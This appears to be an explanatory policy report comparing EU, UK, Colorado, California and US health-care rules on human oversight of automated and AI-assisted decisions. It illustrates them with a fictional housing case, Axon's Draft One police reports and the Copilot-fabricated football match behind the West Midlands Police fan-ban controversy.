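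In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The change would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' compromise text of February 2026 appears to drop the change. That text is only a draft. Article 22 appears to remain as it was for now, and it will change only if the member states' governments and the European Parliament agree on new wording.

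### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems on a high-risk list, though it doesn't give anyone a right to a human decision either. The list includes systems that mark students' work, select job applicants, help officials examine asylum claims, or assess whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits and services. The council's scoring program would probably be on it.

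Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by the resulting decision has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

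Article 86 avoids the problem with "solely" because it covers decisions a person made based on a system's output. The oversight duties are harder to enforce. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how much time a reviewer must have or how many errors she must be able to catch. A council could train its official, give her the power to overrule the program and still leave her seven minutes per file, although the applicant's lawyer could argue that she lacks the "necessary support". In experiments, reviewers who had training or plenty of time still missed many errors.

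Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk list, so it is unlikely to help many people before then.

The Act also exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list. Under Article 6(3), a system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption can cover a system that performs a narrow procedural task or "a preparatory task to an assessment". Preparatory tasks include text and speech processing and the translation of initial documents, according to the Act's explanatory recitals. A system that profiles people, as the urgency scorer does, can't qualify for the exemption.

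So a translation program in a housing office is probably exempt, and the provider of a summariser could make a good case for exemption too. The provider makes this assessment itself, but must document it and register the system. These tasks are preparatory in the sense that they come before the decision, but they can still change the result, as summaries did in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A regulator who took the words "materially influencing" seriously could therefore refuse to exempt a summariser whose output officials read instead of the file.

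### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with looser rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by Inside Privacy).

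Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. The housing applicant's file contained a doctor's note about her asthma. If the programs had processed that note and decided her case without any real human involvement, the council would have needed her explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Leaving the note out of the summary might have made it easier to automate the decision lawfully.

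The Act is clearer than the GDPR about people who review decisions in name only. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a signature alone isn't enough. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and it lets ministers make regulations about which cases qualify.

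The ICO published draft guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026, and the earlier version stays available until the final one is ready (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Wiggin explains that the draft proposes a broad meaning for "decision". This could matter to the applicant, because if the score of 58 is already a decision, the official may have become involved too late to make it a human one. The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

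The Home Office's asylum summaries show how much depends on the final wording. A caseworker who reads the whole interview transcript is clearly meaningfully involved in the decision, but one who reads only the summary may not be. If the ICO decides that reading the summary is enough, asylum seekers will get none of the new safeguards for automated decisions, although they could still rely on ordinary public law.

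### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado's law depends on how much a program influences a decision, so it can apply even when a person makes the final choice. The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers a program that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the program's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or recommending a result. A score of 58 with a cut-off of 60 clearly does this, even if a person signs the decision letter.

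If the housing applicant lived in Colorado and the law covered her council, it would have to do the following:

1. Tell her that it uses such a program. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of refusing her, describe the decision and the program's role in plain language, and explain how to find out more, including what kinds of data the program used.
3. On request, tell her how to obtain her data and correct factual errors. She can't demand a correction of opinions, predictions or scores.
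4. On request, offer her meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The law defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which plainly includes a private landlord but may not include a public housing office, even though government services are on the list.

The definition of meaningful review is stricter than anything in the GDPR. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to conduct the review. She must understand the program's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and must not simply default to that output. She must also consider the relevant primary evidence available. Here that evidence is a letter in Portuguese, so a second official who read only the English translation arguably wouldn't be conducting meaningful review.

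The explanation could also be useful. The August 2026 draft of the detailed rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), doesn't let a deployer tell someone only that she failed to meet "internal standards". If a score was one of the main reasons for the decision, the deployer must disclose the score and the data behind it. A deployer that can't explain how the program influenced the decision is breaking the law, so the council official who told the applicant that the system had produced the result would have put the council in breach.

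### What counts as a minor factor

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The hardest question is when a program's output plays too minor a part in a decision to count. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two answers. The stricter one would exclude an output only if its effect on the decision was trivial. The looser one could exclude an output if other information played a significantly larger part.

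Under both versions, the department would presume that a program materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output about the applicant and decided in line with it. Under the looser version, the deployer could rebut this presumption by showing that the decision-maker had the authority and knowledge to decide, and independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result.

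The department chose the looser version in October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw still objects to the presumption because it covers a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the program. It does, but the deployer has evidence of how its reviewer worked and can use it in its defence. An applicant who had to prove the program's influence would have almost no evidence.

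The looser version has a different weakness. A reviewer can look through plenty of other information and still be swayed by the program, as the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers were. The strict version listed better evidence of independence, a judgement that the reviewer had recorded before seeing the output. If her final decision differs from that judgement, the program's influence is at least visible.

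EPIC, a privacy campaign group that testified at the hearing on 26 October, has the opposite complaint to Crenshaw's. It thinks many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

### Colorado's exemption for language tools

Both versions leave out most of the tools in the housing case. The law doesn't cover a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". The word "solely" has much the same effect here as in Article 22. An LLM that summarises a file and also recommends a refusal isn't exempt, but one that only summarises is, even if its summary leaves out the fact that would have changed the result.

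Because the council used a scoring program, the applicant could still use the law to challenge the mistranslation. The council would have to tell her that she scored 58 partly because she had left home voluntarily. She could reply that this was false, ask for a correction, and have someone reconsider her case. If the council stopped using the scoring program and had officials decide from translated summaries alone, the same mistranslation could lead to the same refusal, but she would have no rights under the law. An organisation could therefore avoid the law by removing its most visible program and keeping the ones whose errors are hardest to notice.

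California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, use a narrower test. They cover a program only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the program's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. When the rules do apply, they can give people more than Colorado's, because businesses must generally offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a human. But a California business can avoid these duties by adding a competent reviewer, while a Colorado business would also have to show that the program's part was minor.

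### The law Colorado repealed

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law drops that duty and no longer requires risk-management programmes or impact assessments.

The difference matters most to people who never complain. Deployers would have had to look for discrimination before anybody reported it under the 2024 law, whereas under the new one a refused applicant has to read the notice, spot the error and ask for a review. That can work when the notice contains a wrong fact about her, but not when the decision was biased in a way the notice doesn't show.

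She also can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would take 40% of one full-time job. Existing discrimination law still applies, and using a program is no defence under it.

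Enforcement may also start slowly. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was then suspended. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the new law too. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. A council that had never checked its translations would be careless, but any violation would probably not be egregious in that sense.

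### Machine translation in US health care

A federal rule for American health care takes a more direct approach to translation. It applies to hospitals, clinics, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. If they use machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations, set out in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*:

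- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The rule depends on how important the text is, whether a person or a program makes the decision that follows. It also requires the check before anyone relies on the translation. If a similar rule had covered housing, a Portuguese speaker would have read the letter before the council refused the application. With such a rule for asylum, a translator would have had a good chance of noticing that "mi jefe" can mean "my father".

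Spoken conversations have stronger protection. A hospital that has to provide interpretation must offer a qualified interpreter for free and can't require patients to bring their own. US immigration officials now require many asylum seekers to bring their own interpreters to interviews that may matter just as much.

Having a person check each page, as the rule requires, reduces but doesn't eliminate the time saved by machine translation. A small clinic may also find it hard to get a qualified translator for a rare language, and might respond to a strict requirement by translating less. The rule limits this risk by also requiring language help to be timely, but the clinic may still have no translator available.

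President Trump made English the official language of the United States in March 2025 and revoked an older order on language access. He didn't repeal this rule, which was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026.

| Law | What triggers it | What the organisation must do | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision without real human involvement, or a score on which others rely heavily | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies | Ask for human intervention, contest the decision, complain to a regulator or sue |
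| EU AI Act | Use of a system on the high-risk list (mostly from December 2027) | Have competent people oversee it, and inform those affected | Ask for an explanation or complain to a regulator |
| UK Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Tell the person and allow a challenge | Respond, ask for human intervention, contest the decision, complain to the ICO or sue |
| Colorado's law | A program that materially influences an important decision (from January 2027) | Give notice and explain a refusal | Correct facts and ask for human review, but not sue under this law |
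| US health care rule | Machine translation of critical, complex or otherwise sensitive text | Have a qualified translator check it | Complain to the federal health department |

The health care rule is the only one of the five that identifies machine translation as a risk and requires a person to check it. If a program changed "he" to "I" while translating a hospital's financial aid form, a human translator would have to review the translation. If it made the same mistake in a letter to a housing office, the translation would count as a preparatory task under the EU's AI Act and as an exempt use of a tool in Colorado.

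## Which arrangements keep someone answerable?

Laws that call for human review mostly leave organisations to work out how to do it. Organisations can add safeguards at every stage, from before they buy a program until after somebody appeals, but researchers have tested few of them. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers mostly argue for accountability mechanisms without measuring them, and often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from individual cases, including two in which police relied on AI-generated text.

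### Before anyone uses the program

An organisation can start by publishing its reasons for wanting a program and the results of a test. This would have helped at the fictional Harwick council, whose manager bought a summariser after a sales demonstration. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that reviewing outputs at the end of the process is too late, because the important choices are already part of the system's design. The housing office's cut-off of 60 is one such choice. Santoro would require suppliers to show, before winning a contract, that their systems respect the agency's limits.

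A public body also needs to know what it will have to justify. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* (2026) that AI doesn't relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though it can make that duty harder to fulfil. For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with characteristics such as dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims, but nobody told them the reasons for the scores. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

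The Dutch reviewers were humans in the loop, but they couldn't defend a suspicion without knowing the grounds for it. By Cofone's standard, the council shouldn't use an urgency score unless an official can explain why it is a good reason to refuse a particular applicant. An LLM's explanation wouldn't be enough, because chatbots can simulate reasoning (Pasquale 2025, *Reason Giving Without Reasoners*).

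An agency may publish a test and then not act on it. The Home Office's pilot included a check on every summary, but the department dropped this check when it put the tool into general use. Outsiders could notice the change only because the department had described the check.

A test should also report error rates for each language and group, which requires many files. The fictional Penbrook council found no omissions in 400 files. If those files had been divided equally among ten languages, each language would have had 40. Finding no omissions in 40 files is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, compared with 0.75% for all 400. A council that can't find 40 letters in Dari has no sound basis for trusting the program with that language and should send its Dari letters to a translator.

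### Somebody who can switch it off

At the housing office, everyone can assume that stopping a faulty program is somebody else's job. Naming an official with the power to stop it removes that excuse. In January 2026, the new acting head of West Midlands Police turned off the force's access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, on his first day in office, after it had supplied a false claim for an official assessment. He said it would stay off until the force had broader policy and guidelines, according to *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence*.

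His decision shows that one person can stop a tool quickly, but he acted only after a national scandal. An official is more likely to act in time if the organisation has decided beforehand when she should. Santoro suggests automatic pauses when a system's results fall outside an expected range. The council could decide, for example, to suspend its translation program for any language in which a monthly check finds serious errors in more than 2% of letters. The official would then need a good reason to keep the program running, rather than to stop it.

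### Notice and correction

Telling people that a program handled their case helps them suspect an error, as it did for Kémy Adé. A notice helps less when the program has left something out, so an organisation should also show people the transcript, translation or summary before it decides.

Adé and D.K. each spotted a mistake by comparing what an organisation had recorded with what they knew. Their cases don't show how many errors people would catch if every office let them check. Some people can't read, and the housing applicant may not read English well enough to notice that "he" has become "I". Translating the English back into Portuguese by machine could hide the mistake, because the same Portuguese verb form can mean either. Asking her whether she or her partner left would be better. It takes a minute on the phone, and she can answer from her own knowledge, which no later reviewer could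 do.

### Police reports drafted by AI

If the applicant disputes her refusal, somebody needs the letter, the translation and the summary to find out where the error occurred. Police in the US have shown that this is difficult when an organisation keeps only the final text.

Axon's Draft One uses a version of ChatGPT to write police reports from the audio from officers' body cameras. It leaves gaps in brackets for the officer to fill in. She is supposed to correct the draft, confirm that she has reviewed it, and copy it into her report. The draft disappears when she closes the window. EFF, a digital rights group, investigated the product in 2025 and found that there was often no way to tell which parts of a report the AI had written.

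Axon deliberately designed its report-writing tool not to keep the AI's drafts. Its product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. Axon also argued that an officer with a word processor doesn't have to save every draft. The company told Ars Technica (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*) that officers remain fully responsible for the content and that a human must edit, review and approve every report.

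The comparison with a word processor is weak because a program writes Draft One's first draft, so keeping that draft would show what the officer accepted or changed. Axon gives officers full responsibility for their reports, but Draft One's design removes the best evidence of how they exercised it. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that he is listening. If the draft turns this into agreement and the officer misses the error, her report will read as though he had agreed. Without the first draft, nobody could later tell whether the program or the officer had misunderstood him. An officer who lied could blame the program, and an honest officer would find it hard to show that the program had made the mistake.

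California now requires police to keep that evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, officers who write a report wholly or partly with AI must disclose this in the report, name the program, and sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on. Before the bill passed, EFF noted that Draft One, as it then worked, couldn't comply.

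The disclosure is useful by itself because it lets a department find the reports written with AI. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, already required officers to mention Draft One in their reports. It searched for the name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such rule and told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of these reports.

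There is less evidence about the stored drafts. A police chief could compare 100 reports with their first drafts to see how much officers changed. If most pairs are identical, either the program is very good or officers are approving drafts without much thought, and listening to some of the recordings would show which. But the law doesn't require this comparison. It also doesn't say who may see the drafts, which matters to defendants. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted by the California State Senate, says police narratives too often "become the default truth".

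The recordings are also necessary because the first draft wouldn't reveal what the software had left out. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) points out that a company selling both report-writing software and other police technology has an interest in what the reports say about its products. It could train its AI to leave out an embarrassing detail, though Stanley is describing an incentive and not a known case.

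Keeping records also has drawbacks. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners, found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed on them, and warned that such records can become a means of surveillance. If the council stores every draft, it stores the applicant's medical details several times. If it logs how long each file is open, the official may leave files open without reading them. The council should therefore limit who can see these records and delete them once nobody can challenge the decision.

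### Evidence that only the provider has

The organisation that owes an explanation may lack the records it needs, even when its supplier has them. When a journalist asked police in Frederick, Colorado, for reports written with Axon's AI tool Draft One, the department struggled to find them. Axon first replied that there was no filter for such reports, then said that it tracked them internally and had exported the data.

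Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), explain why this is common. Several companies may each control part of a system, and the organisation that uses it often logs only its input and output. The log may omit the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds, and any later processing of the output. A provider can also replace a model between spring and autumn. If the housing applicant appeals in autumn, the council could run her letter through the program again and get a correct translation, but it still wouldn't know what the translation the official read had said.

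The council can't supply this evidence later, but it can make the provider preserve it. Its contract could require the provider to:

- record the model version, instructions, retrieved documents and settings behind each output
- keep these records for as long as an applicant can challenge the decision
- announce updates early enough for the council to repeat its tests
- hand over the records for a disputed case within, say, ten days, and allow the council to show them to a tribunal

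A large provider may refuse to negotiate with one council. Councils could buy together, or a legislature could set the terms for everyone, as California did for police reports. If the provider still refuses, the council can't use its lack of evidence as an excuse, because it chose to buy the program on those terms.

### The football match that never took place

Records are useful only if somebody with enough power asks for them. On 6 November 2025, Maccabi Tel Aviv fans were banned from their team's football match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. Responsibility for the ban was spread over several bodies. The Home Secretary, Mahmood, told MPs that the city council made the decision on the advice of a safety advisory group, which acted on a recommendation from West Midlands Police (*West Midlands Police*). The elected commissioner who oversees the force told MPs that "accountability and liability"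 lay with the advisory group, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

The advisory group backed the ban on 16 October. After heavy public criticism, it met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the police wrote a report for it. According to the report, Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023. That match never took place; Copilot had made it up when an employee used it to search. Cooke (2026), then chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

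The invented match can't have caused the original ban, which came eight days earlier. But the committee found that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims about violence at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024, some of them from an AI search. Other errors were human. The later report said the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, which the chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted was a "professional assumption", while Dutch police told the inspectors the number was 1,200. Cooke concluded that the force had been subject to confirmation bias. Blaming Copilot for the whole affair would therefore be scapegoating, since the force was already inclined to believe Copilot's output.

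The second meeting was supposed to be a fresh look, but its evidence was worse than at the start. Cooke found that the police's first briefing, on 7 October, had been broadly accurate. The same force then had to justify a recommendation that had become a national controversy. The committee criticised the group for failing to challenge claims about events that were on the public record.

Fresh reviews can work. Many of the US disability claims that Pasquale and Malgieri discuss succeeded only after a first refusal, although new evidence may explain some of these reversals. The football case suggests that the reviewer should not have to defend the first decision and should start from the original sources. At the housing office, the reviewer would read the Portuguese letter, or have a translator read it to her, and write down her own view before seeing the summary or the score.

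### How the truth came out

In November, The Sunday Times asked Dutch police about the report, and they disputed parts of it. On 1 December, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee asked Guildford where the West Ham match had come from. He said "social media scraping" and denied that it was an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he told them that the force didn't use AI and that somebody had found the match through Google.

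Meanwhile, Cooke's inspectors were interviewing 20 people, one of whom told them that the match came from Copilot. On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee to correct his evidence. He said his belief that the match came from a Google search had been "honestly held", The JC reported. The committee accepted that he hadn't misled it intentionally, but found that others in the force had known about Copilot by 6 January. It criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

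The MPs' questions put the chief constable's account on the record, but the senior officers they questioned didn't know the truth. The inspectors could also talk to other people in the force, but even they couldn't establish exactly what Dutch police had said in a crucial video call, because the officer who took handwritten notes of it had thrown them away. The police commissioner had also looked into the matter, but the committee thought he had put defending the chief constable before holding him to account.

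On 14 January Mahmood said she had lost confidence in Guildford. According to Fox, who teaches police studies at the University of Portsmouth, she had no power to dismiss him and announced new powers. Guildford retired on 16 January, saying the "political and media frenzy" had become harmful to the force, as Jacques (2026) reported in *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism*. He later received £57,800, according to the Droitwich Standard's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*.

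The police watchdog, IOPC (2026), said that Guildford's retirement wouldn't end its interest in him. In August it announced an investigation into Guildford, three officers and the employee alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches, but it had reached no finding against any of them. The investigation at least covers the people who approved the report as well as the one who used Copilot, so the most junior person isn't taking all the blame, as would happen in a moral crumple zone.

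In September the inspectorate's full report recommended that advisory groups declare their use of AI and that a person always verify what it produces, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate also wanted chief constables to set up robust quality checks for intelligence prepared with AI. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced an online course in using Copilot, which police across England and Wales can now take. The course may help, but training didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan from an LLM's bad advice, so the quality checks probably matter more.

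This scrutiny came too late for the Maccabi fans, who missed the match. It also depended on national newspapers and Parliament, which are unlikely to take an interest in one housing application. The council's applicants would need an ombudsman or auditor who can pick files at random, read the originals and interview staff without waiting for a scandal.

### What checking would cost the council

The official at the housing office decides 60 cases a day. Even if the council extended her day by half an hour, to 450 minutes, she would have only 7.5 minutes for each. If deciding a case properly from the original documents takes 20 minutes, she could finish 22 cases in that time, and the other 38 people would have to wait.

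The council could accept fewer cases per day, hire more staff, or check only some of the files. The table assumes that the council refuses 20 of the 60 applicants and that an unchecked case still takes 7.5 minutes. Before automation, each case took 35 minutes.

| Arrangement | Minutes for 60 cases | Full-time officials needed | Cases per official per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check of originals | 450 | 1.0 | 60 |
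| Check one case in ten | 525 | 1.2 | 51 |
| Check every refusal | 700 | 1.6 | 38 |
| Check every case | 1,200 | 2.7 | 22 |
| Before automation | 2,100 | 4.7 | 12 |

Deciding fewer cases costs the council nothing, but it makes homeless people wait for emergency housing. Hiring staff avoids that wait if the council can fund and fill the posts.

Checking a random sample of cases takes little work and is a good way to find out how often the programs fail. Checking one case in ten means 120 checks in 20 working days. If 5% of all files contain a serious error, the sample should turn up about six, and the chance of finding none is about 0.2%. However, nine out of ten applicants with an error in their file won't be in the sample, and it helps them only if the council uses the results to fix the programs and reopen old cases.

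Checking every refusal protects the people with most to lose, but it misses applicants whom the council wrongly accepts. It therefore seems best to check every refusal and a small sample of acceptances.

A full check uses up less than half of the time the council bought the programs to save. The programs cut 27.5 minutes from each case and a full check adds back 12.5, so one official could still decide almost twice as many cases as before automation.

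Investigating disputes uses up some of the time saved. In the earlier example, it took 540 minutes a day for 60 cases. Checking every refusal takes an extra 250 minutes, which the council would recover if the checks prevented just under half of those disputes. Checking every case takes an extra 750 minutes, more than the council would recover even if the checks prevented all of them. The council would have to justify the extra time by the harm it prevents, such as someone spending two months in a hostel.

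The objection is stronger at the Home Office, where reading a transcript takes about three times as much time as the summary tool saves. If a tool saves time only when nobody reads the original, the organisation has to either give up much of the saving or tell the public how many mistakes it will accept.

In her 20 minutes the official would find the missing doctor's note, but she would need a Portuguese speaker to find the mistranslated verb. If six of the day's 60 letters are in other languages and a translator needs 20 minutes for each, the council must pay for another two hours of work a day. It would also need translators who can reply the same day, since the ones it used before took nine days.
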